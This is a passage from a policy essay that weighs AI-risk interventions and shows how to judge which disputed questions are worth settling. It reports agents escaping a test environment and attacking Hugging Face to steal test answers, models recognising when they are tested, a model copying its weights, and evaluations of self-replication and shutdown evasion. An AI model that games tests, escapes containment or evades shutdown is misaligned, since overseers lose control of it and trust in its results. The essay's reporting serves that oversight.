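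A weak audit is therefore much safer when everyone knows it is weak, so the right to describe an audit's limits, which Apollo and METR both negotiated, is nearly as important as the access. Security specialist Jacob Krell rightly warns in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

The White House deadlines could encourage weak audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired at the end of December would have about a month to work before that date. Outside audits hold up under both outlooks if the auditors can see what matters and report what they could not see, but they could be worse than nothing if they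 only supply a certificate.

### Cyber defence

Better computer security keeps intruders out of hospitals, power companies and AI developers. Today's cybercrime is enough reason for an optimist to pay for it. A pessimist also wants to prevent the theft of a powerful model and make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape the systems meant to contain it.

AI has made flaws in software much easier to find, but people still have to fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. So about 4% of the total were fixed, although some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on.

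Large companies can repair flaws in bulk. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. But every customer has to install the repairs, and a rushed repair can break something else. After a string of outages hit American companies and agencies in mid-November, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that the director of national intelligence attributed the one at the National Security Agency to hurried patching. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

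Finding flaws much faster than they are repaired could therefore do harm. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is valuable to a thief, and attackers can study a published repair to learn how to break into systems that don't have it yet. But attackers can run the same searches, so stopping would leave many of the flaws for them to find first. It makes more sense to pay maintainers to repair flaws faster and to start with the dangerous ones. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at around 1.4%.

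Routine cybersecurity measures have the best evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. A hospital that installs updates promptly and keeps offline backups will be safer under either outlook. But the finding applies to criminals using the tools of 2026, and a pessimist would not expect the same precautions to stop a superhuman attacker.

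### Biological defence

Systems that detect a new pathogen early, equipment that cleans indoor air, and stockpiles of good masks work against a virus wherever it came from. An optimist can support them because of natural outbreaks, and a pessimist has the added worry that AI will help someone design a pathogen or will use one itself.

The case for pandemic preparedness doesn't depend on any view about AI. In 2021 the White House published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a plan that would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5–9.3 billion a year. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, the expected loss is $160 billion a year, and the plan would have been worth the money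 if it prevented about 4–6% of that. Both figures are several years old and once a century is a guess, but the plan would still have broken even at three times the cost if it had prevented a fifth of the loss.

Some of the technology is promising but little tested in ordinary buildings. Eadie and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, cut the amount of a bacterium in the air by about 98% using lamps that emit a kind of ultraviolet light thought to be safer for skin and eyes than the usual germicidal kind. The results may be less impressive in a busy office or school, because conditions there are much harder to control than in a test chamber and the lamps produce some ozone.

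Few measures in this group could do more harm than good, and most of those that could are in research. A laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it could cause the kind of outbreak the research is meant to prevent, and a published list of pathogens that detectors miss would help an attacker. Masks, ventilation and routine monitoring carry little of this risk.

From a pessimist's point of view, biological defence is limited because it blocks only one route to catastrophe, though that route might be an important one. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration thought extinction was unlikely partly because killing everyone is hard, and protected workers and clean air would make it harder.

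### Alignment and interpretability research

Both camps in the joint Asterisk essay support alignment research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They agree that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current course, often in ways that tests don't detect. Optimists expect the research to make AI products more reliable, while pessimists expect it to matter most for systems that nobody could control by other means.

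Pessimists also have the main reason to worry about alignment research. A model that follows instructions better is a better product, so the research may help a company sell it sooner and give it more important work. An interpretability tool that shows why a model deceives its users can also show why it writes bad code. Goodfire, an interpretability company and one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, will analyse models during training for debugging as well as alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes it.

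Faster deployment cancels the benefit of safety research if it adds at least as much risk as the research removes. Suppose a new technique cuts the chance that a powerful system is dangerously misaligned from 20% to 15%, but the company then releases the system a year earlier, before other defences are ready. If the earlier release adds two percentage points to the risk, the technique was still worth having, but if it adds seven, a pessimist should conclude that publishing the technique did more harm than good.

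A reassuring test result is especially hard to interpret. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's scores from an automated test of misaligned behaviour, on which lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that models are also getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. Optimists and pessimists can therefore disagree about whether the lower scores show real progress or models that behave well because they recognise the test.

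Interpretability could help tell these explanations apart, but it isn't ready to do so alone. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that they are not reliable enough to be a primary defence.

These problems are a reason to favour research that looks for failures and publishes them. A company that learns its model hides its reasoning has a reason to slow down, whereas a technique that makes the model look better behaved gives the company a reason to speed up. The distinction isn't perfect, though, because engineers can also use a list of failures to polish a product. Few optimists would object to funding either kind of research, so the doubt about whether it does more good than harm comes mainly from pessimists.

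### Restricting open model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Pessimists who want to restrict open weights fear that a criminal will gain a dangerous ability this way, or that a misaligned system will spread beyond anyone's control. Optimists expect a restriction to leave a few companies in charge of AI. A restriction would also weaken defenders, because a hospital or a small security firm could no longer inspect a capable model or run one on its own machines.

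The British security agency found that criminals are already combining cheap open models with automated tools, or buying illicit access to closed models. Losing access to open models would therefore inconvenience these attackers but not stop them.

A restriction in one country would also miss many models, since the best open ones now come from China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind the American frontier, so if America banned open weights, people would mostly download Chinese models instead. Defenders who obey the law would lose access while attackers kept it. Even a pessimist might therefore oppose a national restriction and support a global one.

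Developers can take a milder step by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this before publishing its model's weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%, so the filtered version was still far more capable at hacking than anything the company had released before. Defenders lose little from filtering and the model stays open, so both camps can accept it more easily, but in this case it removed only a small part of the danger.

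American companies could also make their own models harder to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers couldn't learn from American advances, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers obtain by 90–99%. But resellers still offer access through other countries, and copiers can train a model to write software using only the visible actions of an American one. If hiding the reasoning works, open models will fall further behind without anyone banning them. An optimist worried about concentration would see that as a drawback, and defenders who depend on open models would have weaker tools.

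### Pausing AI or capping its capability

A pause or cap is meant to give people time to improve safeguards before AI becomes more powerful. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

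They suggest making the first limit depend on whether people can monitor the models. Their main proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. They don't give a figure for any limit or say who would enforce the limits.

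OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed limits based partly on loss earlier in November, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

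| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains why that shift might be dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If models trained this way are more likely to develop bad goals, the cap could make AI more dangerous even if the pessimists are right about everything else. Anthropic competes with OpenAI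 and has its own reasons to dislike its metric, but the figures in the table are a problem for the proposal regardless of who collected them.

A perplexity cap might at most halve the rate of AI progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the current rate. The estimate is based on *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov compared 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Models of the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, while the best open models gained 13.3. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

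Kaplan's figures suggest that it could be optimistic. GPT-4o and o3 were released about eleven months apart, and in that time the score rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. The two indexes may use different scales, and those months included the introduction of reasoning models, an advance that may not be repeated. But companies under a cap would have a strong incentive to look for another.

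Some committed pessimists support a perplexity cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge that it would do good, though less than other ways of slowing AI. As an absurd example of how a company might cheat, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives no probability to any word containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues also think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

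Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, which is progress that accumulates unused during a slowdown. If a cap lasts a year and researchers keep finding better training methods, companies could apply them all at once when it ends and make a year's progress in a few months. Larsen and colleagues argue that this is worse than no cap only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good. That depends on whether governments and companies use the time, which a cap alone doesn't make them do. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on better methods as well, which would be a stricter measure.

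An optimist thinks a limit on AI's intelligence would have large drawbacks and little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, which the limit wouldn't address. The limit would also delay useful products, and rules that the leading companies help write might protect them from new competitors.

Optimists and pessimists might both fear that China would overtake an America that slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that this is less likely than it sounds. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. By one estimate, this should give them a lead of about 13 months, though Chinese companies have made up about half of it by copying American models. If American companies waited an extra six months to release each new model, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer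 to learn from it. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimates vary a lot, but they weaken the argument that one country can't slow down alone.

Short delays are less contentious. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime, Anthropic is moving more than a hundred employees into security, safety and related work. An optimist loses little from such a delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when the training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Other companies have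 little reason to match a delay they can't check.

### Sorting the interventions

The table separates different versions of the same intervention where they have different signs.

| Group | Intervention | What could make it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Robust in sign | Basic security practice and repair of known flaws | Rushed repairs that break important systems |
| Robust in sign | Masks, air cleaning and routine pathogen monitoring | Very little, if engineers test the equipment first |
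| Robust only in some forms | Disclosure and outside audits | Trust in audits that could not see enough |
| Robust only in some forms | Large-scale searches for software flaws | Finding flaws much faster than people can fix them |
| Robust only in some forms | Alignment and interpretability research | Results that speed up deployment more than they reduce risk |
| Contested | Restrictions on open weights | Concentrated power and weaker defenders |
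| Contested | A lasting pause or cap on capability | Lost benefits, a later rush, or a shift to riskier training |

Filtering an open model's training data and delaying a training run by a few weeks probably belong in the middle group. Neither has much downside if the optimist is right, but the pessimist would expect only a little protection from them.

### Whether the robust measures are enough

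Even partial measures are worth a great deal by a pessimist's own estimate. Suppose the chance of human extinction from AI is 20% and four robust measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk. The chance falls to about 13%. Few other uses of public money could plausibly lower the odds of extinction by seven percentage points.

But 13% would still be terrible, and the calculation assumes that the measures fail independently. Against a superhuman AI, they might all fail together, because a system that can deceive its auditors may also be able to pass the alignment tests and break into well-defended computers.

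People inside and around the AI industry disagree about how much good practice can reduce the risks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The two views are compatible for today's systems, and nobody can yet test which is right about future ones.

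*Being Against Handoverism* describes a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak that relies on the kind of work in the middle group. People would use monitoring and control to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so the misaligned ones never became strong enough to endanger the world. Even this plan needs a limit on how fast AI progresses, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. So if the pessimists are right, the robust measures probably reduce the danger without removing most of it.

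Auditors and alignment research may matter more for what they make possible. A perplexity cap needs auditors who can recognise cheating, and OpenAI's first limit would depend on how well people can monitor a model, which is a question for alignment researchers. A government that had funded both could impose a cap much more competently than one starting from nothing. Some optimists will be suspicious of this funding because a cap becomes more likely once it is practical, but they should expect the same auditors to report that a cap is unnecessary.

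### What would move an intervention to another group

Audits would look more robust if an assessor's finding led a company to delay a model or change its training, and the assessor then confirmed the problem was gone. They would look worse if a company had a serious failure in an area its auditors had recently approved. The reports due from OpenAI's assessors will be an early test, especially if the assessors explain how much the company's redactions affected their conclusions.

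If maintainers have still dealt with only about 4% of the 4,866 software flaw reports a year from now, funders should spend less on finding flaws and more on fixing them. The case that alignment research holds up under both outlooks would be stronger if models kept behaving well in tests that they demonstrably could not recognise as tests.

Filtering would become a much better alternative to restricting open weights if outsiders tried to retrain a filtered model and failed to restore the missing abilities. If they could restore them cheaply, and someone then used the model in a deadly attack that closed models had refused to help with, more optimists would probably accept limits on the most capable open models. The case for those limits would be even stronger if China adopted them too.

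A cap on how intelligent AI may become is the hardest intervention to move into the middle group, because optimists would expect to lose more the longer it lasted. Better measurement would help with the pessimists' doubts. Kaplan suggests tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. If outside auditors could check those figures, a company could agree to stop for a fixed period when any of them passed a set level, and its rivals could see whether it had stopped. A short pause like this might join the middle group. A permanent cap would stay contested until people knew much more about whether they could control AI above that limit.

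## When to keep looking for cruxes and when to stop

Research might at least partly show whether people could control AI above a given limit, and it might answer many of the other questions that divide optimists and pessimists. The 2023 collaboration suggests that no single answer will close much of the gap, but evidence now arrives much faster than it did then. A funder has to decide how much more of this research to pay for and when to act on what it already knows.

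### The case for building a scientific consensus

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes the strongest case for continuing to look for cruxes. Her 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, subtitled *Will we agree about AI risks in time?*, compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are good evidence, because looser rules would probably make it easier for the state to punish people it dislikes. Scientists likewise set aside a lot of reasonable speculation, which makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity, and scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

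Science can establish facts that persuade people whatever they believed beforehand. Cotra doesn't expect optimists and pessimists to agree on their starting assumptions, but they might agree on what an experiment found. Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, yet has some sympathy with their refusal to base policy on speculative probabilities. Cotra thinks governments that relied less on science would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules.

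But AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

Cotra still thinks a useful consensus is possible. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, and everyone now knows the answers. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Cotra doesn't expect the evidence to become as solid as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer. But scientists might agree on enough to justify serious technical standards, because rapid progress in AI also produces evidence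 quickly.

This is a good argument for standards but a weaker one for expecting the two camps to converge. People who disagree about the odds of extinction can agree on how companies must isolate agents during tests, as long as they accept that agents sometimes escape. Optimists and pessimists still disagree about the danger even though the old questions on Cotra's list have clear answers.

A consensus can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, concluded that AI agents could not operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. That summer OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier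 AI systems?* The attack may still fall short of what the experts meant, but a government that relied on their February assessment would have been badly prepared for it. Shorter, more frequent reviews would suit the subject better.

### Measuring which future is arriving

Narayanan and Kapoor want more evidence too. With their new research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure how close AI is to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They also plan to study how fast AI spreads and what limits its effects. This work should help show whether automated AI research will overcome every obstacle or whether people and organisations will still set the pace.

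The most developed part of the plan is a series of tests called CRUX, which gives agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research, to find the limits of what current systems can do. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. Expert reviewers rejected the CRUX agents' first papers, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models and better supporting software.

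METR's November report on Anthropic suggests the opposite. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report's main estimate is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

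Both findings can be true. An agent that can't write an acceptable paper alone may still double the pace of a laboratory in which people choose the questions and agents run the experiments. The important question is whether the remaining human work will limit further acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report most relevant to the dispute.

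Some people changed their minds, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz had expected one, and his views changed very little. All of these people were already worried about AI, so their reactions don't show that the same evidence would change an optimist's mind.

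### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate crux in two ways. Their "value of information" measures how far someone expects the answer to move their own belief. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, the forecaster's estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 15.7%. An answer that moves someone from probability p to probability q scores:

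q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each answer is. Using logarithms gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities, such as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, than plain subtraction would. To make the result easier to interpret, Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The warning sign in this example has about 2% of the crystal ball's value.

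They also looked at the question that each participant would find most informative. For the median member of the concerned group, it was worth 5.3% of a crystal ball, and for the median skeptic 9.5%. The following imaginary questions would be about as informative:

| Forecaster | Estimate now | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
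| Skeptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

A "yes" would cut the concerned forecaster's estimate by three quarters and more than triple the skeptic's. But the best question differed between participants, and no question did nearly as well for a whole group. The best question for the concerned group was worth a median of 2.4% of a crystal ball, and the best for the skeptics was worth 1.15%.

Their other score, the "value of discrimination", measures how far an answer would narrow the gap between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best shared crux was the question about whether AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, the forecasts were:

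| Answer | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.33 |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The skeptic put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and the concerned participant put it at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22% and calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points after the answer, about 5% smaller than before. A plain weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points. Their figure probably differs because they scored the change on a logarithmic scale.

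So most of the agreement expected from the best shared crux comes from a "no", which would reassure the concerned participant rather than move both toward the middle. A "yes" would push them further apart, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly would.

Some answers would increase disagreement on average. The question that would increase it most was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the danger by 2030. The median skeptic gave this only a 3% chance, and if it didn't happen, the concerned group's median estimate would rise to about 32%. One of the five is Paul Christiano. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will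 do better than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

### Where the replication question stands

The answer to the best shared crux is "yes" only if METR or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. No such group appears to have concluded this yet, but models have improved a lot at some of the skills required.

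Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that early in 2026, models still could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use before renting out computers. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it took to be its own weights to new servers.

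Evading shutdown looks harder. METR tested agents from four leading companies in February and March 2026 and concluded that they could not have kept a rogue operation going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down (quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, 2026). METR expected this to become less certain within months.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, compared two 2025 studies and found conflicting evidence on whether models could replicate. One study tested many separate skills and suggested that they could not. The other tested fewer but more complete scenarios and weakly suggested that they could. Neither showed a model sustaining itself without human help through a realistic series of obstacles. Both studies also predate the agents that attacked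 Hugging Face.

That attack, in which agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, shows why even a dramatic event may not settle a crux. An optimist and a pessimist could agree on everything the agents did and still disagree about what it means for the future. Christiano thinks the attack developed in almost the same way as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling agents "rogue" treats them like people and hides more important issues.

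Better investigations would help with that. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents to find out how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An optimist who thinks the agents were only cheating on a test and a pessimist who sees an early takeover attempt should expect different answers.

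The wording of the crux is also open to dispute. Avoiding shutdown could mean running spare copies on servers rented from several cloud companies, or breaking into guarded data centres, which is much harder. If METR announces a "yes" in 2029, the two sides may disagree about whether the feat was impressive enough to count.

Governments have already begun to respond without waiting for an answer. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September 2026. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told the senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do. Such evidence can support a rule about containing agents even if nobody can say whether AI could survive in the wild.

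### How forecasters have done since 2022

Accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far from the 2022 tournament has not correlated with beliefs about existential risk, so it does not yet give people a reason to put more weight on one side's view of the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's detailed results still show where each group went wrong. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

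| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were less accurate on every question, but all four results reflect the same general improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated results.

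The superforecasters' expectation of slow change was a mistake about AI, but it served them better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. These results don't show whether it is better in general to expect slow or fast change.

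Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. A funder who needs a forecast for next year would therefore do better to combine many forecasts and check them against the trend than to search for the most accurate expert.

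More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Results like that might make it clearer whose judgment to trust, but someone who expects the most important decisions to come before 2029 can't wait for them.

Even people close to the research find it hard to keep up. On 14 January 2026, Cotra made predictions about the year's AI progress. In February, Cotra wrote in another post on Planned Obsolescence that the predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

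### Moving a belief and changing a decision

Both of the institute's scores measure changes in belief, but a funder needs to know whether an answer would change what it funds. In the worked example with three projects, p is the probability that the pessimist is right. Faster adoption has the highest expected value when p is below about 0.31, the pause campaign when p is above 0.5, and the robust measure in between.

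Suppose the funder starts at p = 0.4. It would choose the robust measure and expect 2.8 units of good. Before choosing, it could pay for a test with two equally likely results or consult a perfect oracle.

| What the funder could learn | What it would then choose | Expected good | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Robust measure | 2.8 | None |
| That p is 0.35 or 0.45 | Robust measure in both cases | 2.8 | 0 |
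| That p is 0.2 or 0.6 | Faster adoption at 0.2, pause campaign at 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Which worldview is right | Faster adoption or pause campaign | 7.6 | 4.8 |

A test that moves p to 0.35 or 0.45 is worth nothing, because the funder would choose the robust measure anyway. A test that moves p to 0.2 or 0.6 is worth more. At 0.2, faster adoption yields 3.8 units, and at 0.6, the pause campaign yields 4.4. The average is 4.1, which is 1.3 more than without the test. A test that settled the question would give the funder a 40% chance of getting 10 units from the pause campaign and a 60% chance of getting 6 from faster adoption, for an average of 7.6, or 4.8 more than acting now.

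A small change in p can matter if the funder is close to switching options. At p = 0.3, it would choose faster adoption and expect 2.7 units. A test equally likely to move p to 0.25 or 0.35 would be worth about 0.28 units, because the funder would switch to the robust measure at 0.35. By the institute's measure, this test provides only about 1% of the information that a crystal ball would.

A question can change someone's forecast a lot without helping them decide what to do. For example, an optimist at p = 0.05 might face a question that has a one-in-six chance of raising p to 0.25 and otherwise lowers it to 0.01. This question is about 29% as informative as learning the outcome in advance, far more than the typical participant's best question in 2023. But the optimist would fund faster adoption whatever the answer was, so the question has no value for that decision.

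The replication crux could therefore matter more than its 5% suggests. If it resolved "yes", the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would stay near 25%. With the original payoffs, both groups would keep funding faster adoption. But if every payoff in the pessimist's column were 100 times larger, a skeptic at 0.1% would fund faster adoption, while a skeptic at 1% would be almost indifferent between the robust measure and the pause campaign. The two groups would still disagree widely about the odds, but they could probably agree to stop promoting faster adoption.

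Delay reduces the value of any answer. Suppose the test that moves p to 0.2 or 0.6 takes a year, and waiting shrinks every project's effect by the same proportion. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the loss is less than about a third. Even a perfect answer would not justify a delay that removed more than about 63% of the benefit. The funder can often avoid the choice by starting the robust measure now and switching when the result comes in.

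### A stopping rule

A funder should stop looking for an answer and act if any of these is true:

- No plausible answer would change what it does.
- The answer would come too late to affect the decision.
- Finding the answer would cost more, in money and delay, than a better decision would be worth.

The easiest way to apply the rule is to begin with the actions. The funder lists what it could do, then writes down which action it would take after each plausible answer. If the action is the same every time, the funder can stop looking. People looking for cruxes usually begin instead with an interesting question and ask how the answer would change their beliefs, as the participants did in 2023.

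The rule applies to each decision separately. Whether AI can evade shutdown may be irrelevant to a foundation that funds air filters but very important to a regulator writing rules for data centres. An answer is also worth more if many people can use it. A small donor should seldom pay for research to guide a single grant, but a government might reasonably pay for the same research because hundreds of organisations would use the results.

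It is hard to know which answers are plausible. An optimist may stop looking too soon because they can't imagine evidence that would change their mind. The 2023 participants expected most of the candidate cruxes to change their forecasts little or not at all. A funder can reduce this problem by asking someone from the other camp to fill in the list of possible answers, and by checking the list again after a surprise as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

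### What the rule leaves out

Looking for cruxes can be useful even if it doesn't change any immediate decision. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Serious conflicts were rare, and although most of the scholars found the work harder than an ordinary project, most also thought the results were of very high quality and would do it again.

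Some scholars learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One team discovered that its results contradicted an existing model partly because of a choice it had made in analysing its data. Another participant said that people don't change their minds much, but "just open them a little wider".

These reports probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. Tetlock also helped run the 2023 collaboration on AI. The benefits are still plausible, because opponents who have to agree on a method will find weak assumptions that friends would overlook, and people who have worked together may find it easier to negotiate a policy later.

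The search for cruxes can also reveal unexpected agreement, as it did in the 2023 project's thousand-year forecasts and at the workshop that led to the joint Asterisk essay.

A funder should count these benefits, but they don't justify an unlimited search for cruxes. The Asterisk writers got theirs from a two-day meeting and a shared draft, while the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the 2023 project. If the aim is trust or a shared list of policies, a funder can pay for a short meeting on that and leave out the odds of extinction.

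### Applying the rule to automated AI research

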